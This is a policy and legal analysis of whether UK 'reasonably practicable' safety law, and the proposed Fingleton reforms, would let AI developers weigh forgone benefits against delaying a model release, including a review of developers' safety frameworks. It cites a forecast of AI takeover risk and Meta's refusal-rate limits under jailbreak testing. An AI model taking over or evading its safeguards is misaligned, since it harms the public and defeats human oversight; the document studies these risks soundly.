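The counting rule can decide whether the gross disproportion test requires a delay. In the invented example below, if the developer may count only deferred income, a ten-week delay is compulsory if it lowers the chance of an accident by 0.028 percentage points. If the developer may instead count its income as lost, and may set 100 lives its model would have saved against the lives the delay protects, the delay is compulsory only if it lowers that chance by 10.8 points, almost 400 times as much.

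### The threshold formula

The test requires a delay when the harm it is expected to prevent, multiplied by the disproportion factor, is at least the countable cost. The expected harm prevented is the reduction in the accident's probability times the harm the accident would do:

disproportion factor × reduction in probability × harm ≥ countable cost

Rearranging this gives the smallest reduction that makes the delay compulsory:

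smallest reduction = countable cost ÷ (disproportion factor × harm)

Suppose an accident would kill 1,000 people, each death prevented is worth £2 million, and the disproportion factor is 10. The harm is then £2 billion, or £20 billion after applying the factor.

The £2 million is a round number close to the official values. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts the cost of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 is for the loss of life itself and £570,000 for financial costs such as lost output and health care. The employer bears only about £111,200 of the total, so a dutyholder who uses HSE's figure weighs harm that falls almost entirely on other people. For road deaths in Great Britain, Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2022 prices* gives £2,411,659, in 2023 prices despite the title. Using HSE's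 £2,264,000 would lower the 0.8% threshold in the next table to about 0.7%.

### Four ways of counting

The income figures come from the earlier ten-week example, in which the loss is £5.6 million if the model's retirement date moves with its release and £160 million if it doesn't. The last two rows assume that releasing the model on time would have saved 100 lives. Current guidance would generally not let a developer count those lives.

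| What the developer counts | Countable cost | Lives deducted from those protected | Smallest reduction that requires the delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deferred income only | £5.6 million | None | 0.028% |
| Lost income | £160 million | None | 0.8% |
| Lost income, plus the 100 lives as a cost | £360 million | None | 1.8% |
| Lost income, with the 100 lives set against lives protected | £160 million | 100 | 10.8% |

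The reductions are in percentage points over the model's year on sale. In the first three rows, the reduction is the countable cost divided by £20 billion. In the fourth, the delay must protect 100 people to make up for the 100 lives forgone, plus eight more to match the £160 million of lost income, because each further life protected counts for £20 million after the disproportion factor is applied. The total is 108 people on average, which is 10.8% of 1,000.

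### Why it matters which side the lives are on

If the 100 lives the model would have saved are counted as a cost, the disproportion factor applies only to the lives the delay protects. Each protected life then counts for £20 million and each forgone life for £2 million, so protecting 10 people offsets the loss of 100. If the forgone lives are counted on the risk side instead, the developer subtracts them before applying the factor, and each one cancels one protected life.

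Suppose the delay would lower the accident's probability by 5 percentage points, saving 50 lives on average, but would also lead to 100 deaths that the model would have prevented. If those 100 deaths count as a cost, the test would still require the delay, even though it would be expected to increase total deaths by 50. If they count on the risk side, the developer could release the model on time.

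The difference shrinks if the developer may subtract only the part of the risk it controls, as HSE's withdrawn guidance for inspectors provided. If that part were one tenth, the developer would subtract 10 lives and the threshold would be 1.8%, the same as when all 100 lives count as a cost.

Discounting would add a second difference. Drugs take years to develop, so the forgone lives might lie a decade away. HSE's cost-benefit checklist sets a maximum rate of 1.5% a year for discounting future health and safety benefits, but a minimum of 3.5% for future costs. The lower rate for health reflects HSE's view that people value safety more as they become richer. Over ten years, 100 lives counted on the risk side would fall to about 86, lowering the threshold from 10.8% to 9.4%. The £200 million, treated as an ordinary cost, would fall to £142 million, lowering that threshold from 1.8% to 1.5%.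 A developer could reasonably object that the discount rate for a life should not depend on whether it is counted as a risk or a cost.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, puts forgone lives and accident deaths on the same scale. It compares launching an AI far more capable than humans with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would raise this to about 1,400 years by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and that a failed launch would kill everyone at once. Under these assumptions, launching increases life expectancy as long as the chance of failure is below 97%.

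He applies no disproportion factor. If each year of life lost in a failure counted ten times as much as a year gained, the limit would fall from 97% to about 77%. The factor matters more when the benefits are smaller. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the same factor would lower the limit from 33% to about 5%.

### Changing the factor and the number of deaths

The next table repeats the four calculations with other disproportion factors and death tolls, keeping the forgone lives at 100.

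| Deaths in the accident | Factor | Deferred income | Lost income | Lives as a cost | Lives set against lives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.14% | 4% | 9% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.09% | 2.7% | 6% | 12.7% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.028% | 0.8% | 1.8% | 10.8% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.28% | 8% | 18% | Never required |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.0028% | 0.08% | 0.18% | 1.08% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.008% | 0.018% | 0.108% |

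The four cases keep the same order in every row. The gap between the last two columns is:

(forgone lives ÷ deaths in the accident) × (1 − 1 ÷ factor)

This is positive for any factor above 1. At a factor of exactly 1, which is an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, it makes no difference which side the lives are counted on.

Raising the factor from 2 to 10 divides the first three thresholds by five but lowers the last only from 14% to 10.8%. Ten percentage points of the last threshold come from weighing lives lost to the delay against lives it would save, and neither the factor nor the price of a death affects that part. If the accident would kill only 100 people, the delay could never save more people than would die because of it, so the test could not require it.

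The order of the thresholds can change if the developer's income is only deferred but the developer may also count forgone lives. Deferred income plus 100 forgone lives counted as a cost gives a threshold of 1.03%, which is higher than the 0.8% for lost income alone. Making up the difference between lost and deferred income takes 78 forgone lives if they count as a cost, but only eight if they count as a risk. A developer that can claim even modest medical benefits would therefore gain more from having those lives accepted as a risk than from proving that the model's retirement date was fixed.

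A delay also cannot remove more risk than the model poses. If the accident had a 5% chance of happening, the delay would have to remove about a sixth of that risk to reach the 0.8% threshold, and more than a third to reach 1.8%. It could not reach 10.8%. If the chance were 1%, the delay could not reach even the 1.8% threshold.

For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the choice of counting rule matters only at risks that HSE would not tolerate from a factory. Even the lowest threshold in the example, 0.028%, is above HSE's criterion of 1 in 5,000 a year, or 0.02%, for industrial accidents that could kill 50 or more people. If a regulator applied this criterion to AI models, despite HSE's caution about using it for other kinds of hazard, any model risky enough for the formula to require a delay would already be too risky for cost-benefit analysis to justify. For an accident that kills 10,000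 people, the deferred-income threshold falls below the criterion, but the other three stay above it.

### Published estimates of what a delay or safeguard achieves

No published estimate appears to isolate how much delaying one model's release lowers the chance of an accident. The closest figures are for longer, industry-wide pauses or for safeguards against one kind of misuse.

*How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, considers the period between an AI that fully automates coding and one that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work. The group supposes that rushing through this period in 18 months would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that the chance would fall to around 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. The group says it is highly uncertain and offers these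 numbers "for the sake of example".

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models the fall from 75% to 40% as the result of a 12-month pause, and calculates that each month of safety research would have to remove 8.3% of all later danger to produce that fall. Because Gan derived this rate from the assumed result, it is not independent evidence that a pause works. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger.

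At that rate, a ten-week pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 68%. The same rate would lower a 5% chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people to about 4.1%. The test would require the delay for that 0.9-point reduction if the developer counted only its lost income as a cost, but not if it also counted 100 forgone lives.

A pause can also increase risk if it starts too late. In a version of Gan's model where safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start still lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 4.7 percentage points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the company later spends less time at the most dangerous stages. But if the pause begins after about month 13, the company spends the year holding a more dangerous model, and the risk rises. The formula would then never require the delay, no matter which costs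 the developer could count.

Better evidence exists for safeguards against biological misuse, although it consists of expert forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts and 22 skilled general forecasters, who estimated the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert's estimate was 0.3% as a baseline and 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The latter estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

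The safeguards together therefore remove 0.85 percentage points a year, well above every threshold for an accident with 100,000 deaths. If the developer's part accounted for only 13% of that reduction, it would justify a ten-week delay even if 100 forgone lives were counted on the risk side. But the experts were estimating the effect of measures taken by the whole industry, and one company's safeguard would achieve less if people could use a competitor's unprotected model instead. The experts' forecasts of AI progress were also too slow. Most expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

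Another study, *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates how much risk AI would add, which limits how much a safeguard could remove. It supposes that AI helps an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates make viruses as complex as influenza, and helps them plan attacks. The annual chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. A safeguard that prevented 1% of those deaths would save about 120 people a year, enough to require the delay in all four cases.

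*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks. They expected realistic mitigation to make every risk less severe, but even with it they gave each at least a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The chance was 12% for dangerous capabilities, and also for weapons and cyberattacks. These estimates cover the whole world and assume many measures, so a developer could not use them to estimate the effect of delaying its own model.

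### What regulators would accept

Developers don't know accident probabilities for frontier models with anything close to the precision of 0.028%. An engineer estimating the chance of a chemical explosion can usually draw on records of how often valves and pipes fail, but a developer has no such record for a new model. HSE expects a dutyholder with limited information to vary the inputs to its analysis and check whether the result changes, especially if it is using the analysis to reject a safety measure.

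Suppose a developer counts £160 million of lost income and estimates that the delay would lower the accident's probability by 0.5 points. That is below the 0.8-point threshold, so the calculation appears to allow release. But if the true reduction were three times the estimate, or 1.5 points, the test would require the delay. As with the chemical plant, HSE would find that margin too small unless the developer had already used cautious figures. The estimate would have to be below about 0.27 points to leave a threefold margin.

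Estimates of forgone lives would need similar caution. With 100 lives on the risk side, allowing for the same error in the probability lowers the threshold from 10.8% to 3.6%. If the developer had also overstated the number of lives by a factor of three, the threshold would fall to about 1.4%. The highest of the four thresholds is therefore also the most dependent on a forecast of medical benefits that nobody can yet check.

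Neither regulator would accept the calculation alone as the developer's case. ONR doesn't expect a cost-benefit analysis in most ALARP demonstrations, and wants the case to rest mainly on reasoned argument and supporting evidence.

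## Would the reform proposed for nuclear safety let forgone benefits in?

The reform would let some of them in if the government adopted it as written. Fingleton recommended that safety law take into account, among other things, whether a safety measure might prevent a "desirable activity". A developer could then cite what the public loses from a delay, which HSE and ONR now exclude. In March 2026 the government accepted the recommendation in principle but promised a narrower change, and it has since fallen behind its own timetable. The idea is much older than the reform, and the Ministry of Defence and judges hearing claims for damages already take account of an activity's value.

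### Where an activity's value already counts

In 1995, 18-year-old John Tomlinson broke his neck diving into shallow water in a lake at a Cheshire country park. Signs prohibited swimming, but visitors ignored them. The local council had planned to cover the lake's sandy beaches with soil and plants to keep people out of the water, and Tomlinson argued that it should already have done so. In *Tomlinson v Congleton Borough Council* (2003), the House of Lords rejected his claim. Lord Hoffmann said that a court must weigh the likelihood and seriousness of an injury against the cost of preventing it and the social value of the activity that causes the risk. The planting would have cost the council little, but it would have taken the beaches away from the many people who used them safely.

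Visitors bore that loss, not the council, so HSE's rule about the dutyholder's own costs would have excluded it. Hoffmann treated it as a strong reason not to act. The Court of Appeal had reasoned similarly in Watt, the 1954 case about the firefighter and the heavy jack, where a trapped woman's life was at stake.

Parliament put this reasoning into section 1 of the Compensation Act 2006, which covers claims in England and Wales for negligence or breach of statutory duty. When a court decides whether a defendant should have taken a precaution, it may consider whether requiring that precaution might prevent a desirable activity, limit it or change how people carry it out. A developer sued by someone its model had harmed could therefore argue that waiting longer would have deprived the public of a useful product. Section 1 would not apply if HSE prosecuted the developer under the 1974 Act for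 the same release, because the section covers only civil claims.

The Ministry of Defence goes further and counts military value within ALARP itself. The 2007 edition of its safety management standard, Defence Standard 00-56, defined the cost of reducing a risk to include "the loss of defence capability" as well as money and other resources. Defence guidance has also called this consideration "operational imperative". If fitting new seals would ground a helicopter fleet and leave troops without transport, the ministry could weigh that loss against the risk of flying with the old seals. The ministry has revised the standard since 2007, so the definition is evidence of how defence has understood the test but may not match the current wording.

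The defence practice is probably not an exception to the rule that dutyholders count only their own sacrifice. Defence is the ministry's undertaking, so a lost capability is the ministry's own loss, as lost production is a factory's. Patients' treatments are not part of an AI developer's undertaking in the same sense. A criminal court is unlikely to test the ministry's approach, because the 1974 Act does not allow Crown bodies to be prosecuted.

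### Baker v Quantum Clothing and the word "gross"

Forgone benefits could also count if judges stopped requiring the disproportion to be gross and treated "reasonably practicable" much like the ordinary duty of care in negligence. Lord Mance suggested something close to this in *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011).

The claimant, Stephanie Baker, had worked in the knitting industry of Derbyshire and Nottinghamshire and said factory noise had damaged her hearing. The noise was mostly between 85 and 90 decibels, and a government code from 1972 treated 90 decibels as the limit for a working day. She sued for negligence and under the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to make workplaces safe so far as was reasonably practicable. The Supreme Court found for the employers by three to two. The majority, Lords Mance, Dyson and Saville, judged whether a workplace was safe by the standards of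 the time and treated the code as good evidence of those standards. Lords Kerr and Clarke dissented and took a stricter view of the duty.

Mance also called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on a statute that requires the employer "simply to show that he did all that was reasonably practicable". He thought that what is reasonably practicable depends on largely the same considerations as a negligence claim. If so, a court could perhaps weigh an activity's social value under the 1974 Act too, although Mance did not discuss this.

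Fingleton reports that lawyers disagree about whether the remark is binding. Lower courts must follow the reasoning a Supreme Court decision depends on, but not comments the court did not need to make. Once the majority had held that the workplaces were safe by the standards of the time, it did not need to decide what "reasonably practicable" required, so the remark is probably not binding. The case also concerned a different Act. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, attributes the remark to "the Court", which makes it sound weightier than a comment in one of several judgments.

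But a Supreme Court judge's comment is persuasive, and the case law before Baker was not uniform. Fingleton quotes an early formulation under which the test was only whether the time, trouble and expense of precautions were "disproportionate to the risk", without the word "gross". HSE and ONR have kept the stricter version, and a developer that relied on Mance's remark would take a considerable legal risk.

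### What Recommendation 8 would change

Fingleton's solution is to settle the point in legislation. Recommendation 8 of his review would replace gross disproportion with a test of "what is proportionate", which would depend on six factors:

- the nature of the hazard
- how likely it is to occur
- how much harm it could do, and to how many people
- the cost, time and difficulty of the measure
- any relevant policy guidance from the Secretary of State or the regulator
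- whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity "either at all, to a particular extent, or in a particular way"

The last factor closely follows the wording of the Compensation Act 2006, but it would have more force. Under the Act a court *may* consider the effect on a desirable activity, whereas Recommendation 8 would make that effect part of the definition of the duty. The recommendation would also apply in criminal cases. Its wording does not limit the value of the activity to its value for the dutyholder, and in Tomlinson the value that mattered was its value to the public.

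For AI, the factor would most clearly cover indefinite withholding, which prevents people from using the model. It would also cover a restricted release, which prevents some uses. It is less clear whether it would cover a ten-week delay, since the wording includes extent and manner but not timing. The developer could argue that ten weeks without the model limits the extent of its use, and a regulator could reply that the delay doesn't prevent any use, because the model is still released.

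The review's purpose supports the developer's reading. Fingleton wants regulators to accept cost-benefit analyses that recognise "the potential impact of significant delays". The interim report of his Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) already had a section on "insufficient understanding of the cost of delays". According to the law firm CMS's summary of that report, *Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce publishes Interim Report on UK nuclear regulatory system*, the Taskforce wanted regulators to justify their interventions in light of broader economic and societal impacts.

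The recommendation does not define "desirable". Swimming, sunbathing and generating electricity are easy cases, but a general-purpose AI model can help a researcher study a virus and help somebody else misuse one. A court might judge the release as a whole or only the uses that the safety measure would block. If OpenAI withheld a model's hacking features, for example, the relevant activity might be legitimate security testing. The policy guidance factor could settle some of these questions, because a minister could issue guidance that treats a type of model as desirable or as especially dangerous.

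### The effect on a ten-week delay

Dropping the word "gross" could matter more to an AI developer than the new factor would. In the running example, a ten-week delay costs the developer £160 million if its income is lost and £5.6 million if it is deferred, and patients lose £90 million by waiting for treatment.

Fingleton does not say how far cost may exceed benefit under his test, so the table uses factors of 10, 2 and 1, where 1 is an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. For each factor, it shows the least harm a delay must prevent before the test requires the delay. The table includes the patients' loss as a cost, which is the most natural reading of the desirable activity factor.

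| Disproportion factor | Lost income only | Lost income and patients' loss | Deferred income only | Deferred income and patients' loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | £16 million | £25 million | £0.56 million | £9.6 million |
| 2 | £80 million | £125 million | £2.8 million | £47.8 million |
| 1 | £160 million | £250 million | £5.6 million | £95.6 million |

Suppose, as before, that the delay would prevent £100 million of harm. With a factor of 10, the developer must delay whether or not it can count the patients' loss. With a factor of 1 and lost income, it may release the model on time even without counting that loss. The patients' loss changes the result only with a factor of 2 and lost income, where it raises the threshold from £80 million to £125 million. If the income is only deferred, the developer must delay in every case, although the margin is small with a factor of 1. With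 that factor, the developer would gain nothing by presenting a late treatment as an added risk.

The change would be smaller for many nuclear sites. ONR uses two numerical benchmarks for each type of risk. New facilities should at least meet the Basic Safety Level, and inspectors normally stop pressing for further reductions once risk is below the Basic Safety Objective. Fingleton says that, in practice, the industry has understood the disproportion factor to be 10 at the Level and 1 at the Objective. A plant near the Objective may therefore already be using something like ordinary proportionality. AI models have no such benchmarks, so a developer could not tell which factor applied.

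### A presumption for very small risks

Recommendation 6 would affect the scope of the duty differently. Fingleton asks ministers to define tolerable risk and to direct ONR to treat risks at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP unless there are "strong and compelling reasons to the contrary". An operator whose risk was that low would normally not have to compare costs and benefits.

He argues that the present benchmarks are too strict. HSE's broadly acceptable risk for a member of the public is a 1 in 1 million chance of death a year, and the standard radiation model assumes a 5% chance of fatal cancer for each sievert of radiation. Dividing one by the other gives ONR's objective for people living near a nuclear site:

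0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts a year

The average person in Britain receives a radiation dose of about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, so the objective is less than a hundredth of that.

The same presumption would be much more permissive for AI, because a widely used model could expose the whole population, not just a site's neighbours. Across Britain, a 1 in 1 million risk would mean about 69 deaths a year on average. A regulator that copied the presumption could treat that risk as ALARP without asking the developer whether a short delay would reduce it. To prevent this, the regulator would need to set a separate limit on total deaths or count the number of people exposed as a compelling reason to look further.

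### What the government promised in March 2026

The government responded on 13 March 2026. It accepted the principle of all 47 recommendations but will not take some of them forward exactly as Fingleton proposed (Minhinick, *Building our nuclear nation*, 2026). Recommendation 8 appears to be one of these. In the main text of the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), ministers promise to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation so that nuclear employers can tell what it means, which is a smaller change than replacing the phrase. But in the annex they promise regulations that clarify "the legal definition of proportionality", having regard to Fingleton's suggestions, so the final test could still resemble his.

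Neither passage mentions desirable activities. A definition could set a disproportion factor without changing the list of countable costs, so the public's forgone benefits would still not count. It could also keep the present factor and widen the list. Until ministers publish a draft, a developer cannot tell whether they intend either.

The response also reverses the comparison in Edwards by describing the duty as applying provided that the *benefit* is not grossly disproportionate to the cost. Taken literally, this could excuse an employer from the most worthwhile measures, such as spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. Ministers presumably meant that the duty does not apply when the benefit is far too small for the cost, which amounts to the existing test. The slip does little damage in a policy paper but could cause confusion in regulations.

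Separately, the government intends to legislate so that ONR can consider national security, climate and economic growth, which it now leaves out. In the Energy Security and Net Zero Committee's *Revisiting the nuclear roadmap* (2026), a transcript of evidence to MPs, ONR's Paul Fyfe said the regulator was still discussing with the government how best to do this. Andy Mayall of the Environment Agency told the same hearing that his agency already has to weigh social, economic and environmental costs and benefits when deciding on permits.

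This power would add to the strategic factors that ONR can already weigh after its ALARP judgement, and would leave the operator's duty unchanged. It would help an AI developer only if Britain created a similar regulator for model releases. The government also speaks of giving ONR a statutory objective to further the government's growth, climate and security goals. That would be stronger than permission to consider those goals, because it would give ONR a reason to favour projects that serve them.

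### Progress since the response

An expert panel was to report on tolerable risk by June 2026. The government then planned to consult on the legal definition by summer and finalise any changes before the end of the year. The panel's task included judging whether HSE's framework adequately balances nuclear risks against nuclear benefits, and whether to adopt Fingleton's presumption for very small risks.

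The panel's statement was due in June and appears to be late, since Wangmo reported that risk definitions due that month were overdue. The same assessment, by the think tank Centre for British Progress, found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations by the end of September.

No consultation on the meaning of "grossly disproportionate" appears to have opened either. ONR's public consultation from 27 July to 18 September covered its own Safety Assessment Principles, the guidance its inspectors use to judge safety cases (nuclear-news, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026). ONR expected to publish the final version in December. Fyfe had told MPs that the wider review would cut ONR's guidance by 30% to 40%. Shorter guidance may affect how inspectors apply the test, but it cannot change the legal duty.

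The King's Speech in May also announced a bill to carry out Fingleton's recommendations but gave very little detail about its contents, according to *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026), an article by the barristers' chambers 39 Essex Chambers. In September ONR and the Environment Agency told ministers what they had changed or planned to change to speed up licensing (World Nuclear News, *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms*, 2026). The defence secretary, Wes Streeting, later told the Commons that his department had begun work ahead of the legal changes that some recommendations need, and the government's overall deadline remains the end of 2027 (UA.News, *MoD begins implementing Fingleton Review recommendations*).

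For now, nuclear operators work under the existing duty and the UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*. BAT, or "best available techniques", is the equivalent standard for environmental protection. The principles still start from the rule that those who create risks are responsible for managing them.

### Objections and replies

Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone, who study science and technology policy at the University of Sussex, doubt that regulators are too cautious. In nuclear-news' *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), they say Fingleton asserts this without evidence that readers can easily check. They also say that the ALARP principle developed because nuclear accidents can have severe and lasting consequences, and that events have often confirmed risks that people had at first denied.

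Fingleton does give examples. During the assessment of one reactor design, the designer added expensive filters that reduced emissions by only a ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. Inspectors also questioned how the same reactor would handle its spent fuel, and one alternative would have required a ramp 230 metres long. ONR eventually accepted the original design. But Fingleton doesn't reference the evidence for his case studies, because he wanted contributors to speak openly. Stirling and Johnstone are therefore right that outsiders can't check it.

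The examples also give only limited support for changing the legal test. Fingleton calls the alternatives to the fuel design "grossly disproportionate", so the existing test, properly applied, would not have required them. Under the same law, the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, saved about £94 million and nine months by persuading its regulators to accept more proportionate earthquake protection. These cases support better training for inspectors and more assertive operators. To justify removing "gross", Fingleton would need examples of measures that cost two or five times their benefit and that operators should have been free to refuse.

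Stirling and Johnstone's second objection is that Fingleton took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given and did not compare it with other sources of low-carbon energy. This matters for forgone benefits because what the public loses when a reactor is late depends on what would replace it. If gas fills the gap, the loss includes extra carbon emissions and pollution, but if wind power and storage fill it, the loss is much smaller. An AI developer that cited a desirable activity would also have to consider what would replace its model, since many of a delayed model's users could carry on with an older model or buy a competitor's.

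Other critics worry about public confidence. At the committee hearing, the MP Lizzi Collinge asked whether people would still support nuclear power if they thought the government was reducing safety controls. Mustafa Latif-Aramesh, a lawyer on Fingleton's Taskforce, replied that "complexity is not safety" and that simpler rules would make risks easier to understand. The British Safety Council's *A new path for nuclear* makes a related argument, based on research on control rooms, that workers who concentrate on passing audits can lose their sense of what is happening in the plant.

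This is a good argument against needless paperwork, but it does not cover measures that reduce risk and cost somewhat more than the reduction is worth. The present test requires many of those measures, and ordinary proportionality would not. The government has promised that its changes will not reduce the protection of workers and the public. It could keep that promise by defining "gross" more clearly, but it probably could not remove the word without breaking the promise, unless the money saved made people safer in some other way. The government undertook to consult trade unions as well as industry on this point. Because that consultation has not happened, workers' representatives have also had no formal chance to object.

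Latif-Aramesh also told MPs that "there is also a risk in not doing anything", and that the risk of failing to build nuclear power was high enough to justify looking for faster ways to deliver it. This is an argument from forgone benefits, and AI developers make a similar one. Ministers can reasonably weigh it when they decide how much nuclear power Britain needs. It is less convincing as a reason for one operator to omit one safety measure, because a single measure, such as a valve, seldom decides whether a reactor gets built. Pausing an AI model is different because the pause is itself the safety measure, and it holds back the whole product.

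### Would the change reach AI developers?

A new definition could apply to AI developers only if it extended beyond nuclear sites. 39 Essex Chambers thinks Recommendation 8 could affect every high-hazard industry under the 1974 Act. Fingleton addressed his recommendations to the nuclear sector, but he also called for changes to HSE's general guidance on risk. The Act also uses the same phrase, "reasonably practicable", for a reactor, a warehouse and, if section 3 covers it, the release of an AI model.

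The government seems to want a narrower effect. It describes the definition as help for nuclear employers and has ruled out changing HSE's tolerability framework, which other regulators also use. But the annex to its response does not expressly limit the new regulations to nuclear sites. It proposes making them under section 15 of the 1974 Act, which gives ministers a general power to make health and safety regulations. Fingleton had cited section 50, which deals mainly with how ministers use that power. 39 Essex Chambers suggests that the bill may need to amend the Act or provide a new power to give the change a clear legal basis.

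If the definition covered every employer and included the desirable activity factor, an AI developer could cite the public's losses in a criminal case much as it already can in a negligence claim. If it covered only nuclear sites, courts would have to give the same phrase two meanings, and lawyers in other industries would probably argue that the nuclear version showed what Parliament now considered reasonable. An AI company or regulator that adopted ALARP voluntarily would have to say which version it was using.

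## How do AI developers and safety-case authors treat forgone benefits?

The main AI developers all mention their models' benefits in their safety policies, but they treat those benefits differently. Anthropic openly weighs benefits against risk. Google DeepMind does so when it considers publishing a model's weights. OpenAI and Meta set limits on risk and make no provision for adjusting them in light of benefits. None of the four uses the gross disproportion test, and their rules would often lead to different conclusions from HSE's.

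### The limit agreed in Seoul

In May 2024 sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to set thresholds above which it would consider a model's risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them.

This resembles the top region of HSE's tolerability framework, where benefits normally cannot justify the risk. But HSE sets its limits for everyone, while each company that made commitments in Seoul chose its own. A company could therefore consider benefits when setting its threshold, and could move the threshold later without openly breaking its promise.

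METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, listed twelve developers with published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By then the companies were already setting their own limits, and in 2026 two of the largest developers loosened theirs.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model that had crossed a danger threshold only after installing the required safeguards. If it could not install them immediately, it had to reduce the risk to "acceptable levels" in the meantime. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still includes strict standards of this kind, but as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone, and its firm promises to delay now depend on what its competitors do.

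Meta originally promised to "stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and it could not mitigate the risk. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced that policy in April 2026, omits those words. It changes the instruction for critical models from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

Meta still formally forbids deployment unless its safeguards work. It also made this limit easier to reach by counting a model as high-risk if it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, rather than only if it could "uniquely enable" one. But Meta now starts from the assumption that it will find adequate safeguards, and it withholds a model indefinitely only if it never does.

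### Fixed limits on risk

OpenAI comes closest to the Seoul promise. It will not deploy a model with "High" capabilities until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. For a model with "Critical" capabilities, it will halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a higher standard.

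OpenAI's framework presents benefits as reasons for building the models. For example, the same biological skills that could help someone make a weapon could also lead to "discoveries and cures". But the release rule refers only to risk. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

The word "sufficiently" is open to interpretation. Two executives could disagree, on the same evidence, about whether the remaining risk is small enough, and the value of the release might influence them without appearing in the written reasons. HSE's approach at least requires a company to state what it would lose and defend the figure.

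OpenAI seems to accept partial halts, since its August 2026 pause on GPT-6 Astra covered only the internal work that did not meet strengthened controls. In May it had published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a section on deciding whether a risk is acceptable. OpenAI (2026) described the new framework as a way to show that its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, and said its older framework remained the foundation.

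Meta sets a more specific limit and will deploy a high-risk model only if safeguards reduce the risk to that of a "moderate or lower" model, meaning one that could not substantially contribute to any of the catastrophes Meta has described. In an illustration for biological weapons, Meta would require the model to refuse or safely answer at least 80% of dangerous requests in a test, and at least 40% when testers use a typical set of techniques to get around its safeguards.

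Such a limit is stricter than the gross disproportion test in one way and weaker in another. If the model refuses 30% of the time under attack, Meta can't release it, no matter how much revenue is lost or medicine delayed. But if it refuses 45% of the time, the limit doesn't require Meta to ask whether another month's work would raise the figure to 70%. HSE would ask, because a tolerable risk must still be as low as reasonably practicable. Meta says it may add safeguards as a precaution when a model is within the limit, but does not promise to.

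Meta also has a section on benefits. Staff record each new frontier model's expected benefits during planning, alongside its intended uses and likely computing needs. Meta says it cannot measure these benefits well because risks and benefits emerge gradually and at different times, the value of scientific research is very hard to quantify, and even a figure for revenue or productivity does not show how much the benefit matters to society. Meta still thinks it should consider benefits, partly because this encourages it to choose safeguards that reduce risk without destroying a model's usefulness.

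This is a sensible reason to compare safeguards, and HSE would also prefer a cheap measure to a costly one that worked equally well. But it gives no rule for cases where every adequate safeguard destroys the benefits. Meta's Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether to deploy the model, based on an analysis of the remaining risk. Meta adds that final decisions may consider factors outside the framework. These could presumably include benefits, as a reason to release a model that has met the limit.

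### Weighing benefits openly

Anthropic gives benefits the broadest stated role. Under its policy, it aims to ensure that the benefits of its models exceed their costs for the world at large. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on its deployed models and some internal ones, in which it must explain whether and why it believes corresponding benefits justify the risks.

Anthropic must do a further analysis if it concludes that AI systems like its own impose a high risk across the industry and it defends going ahead partly because other companies' models make its own contribution to that risk smaller. The analysis must set out the benefits, "if any", of keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier, which may include its ability to contribute to safety research and policy. HSE would exclude most of these benefits, because a better-informed government or a safer industry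 is a gain for other people and is hard to attribute to one release.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must also approve the report if the comparison with other companies' models plays a major part in the decision. They don't have to approve a report that relies on benefits alone.

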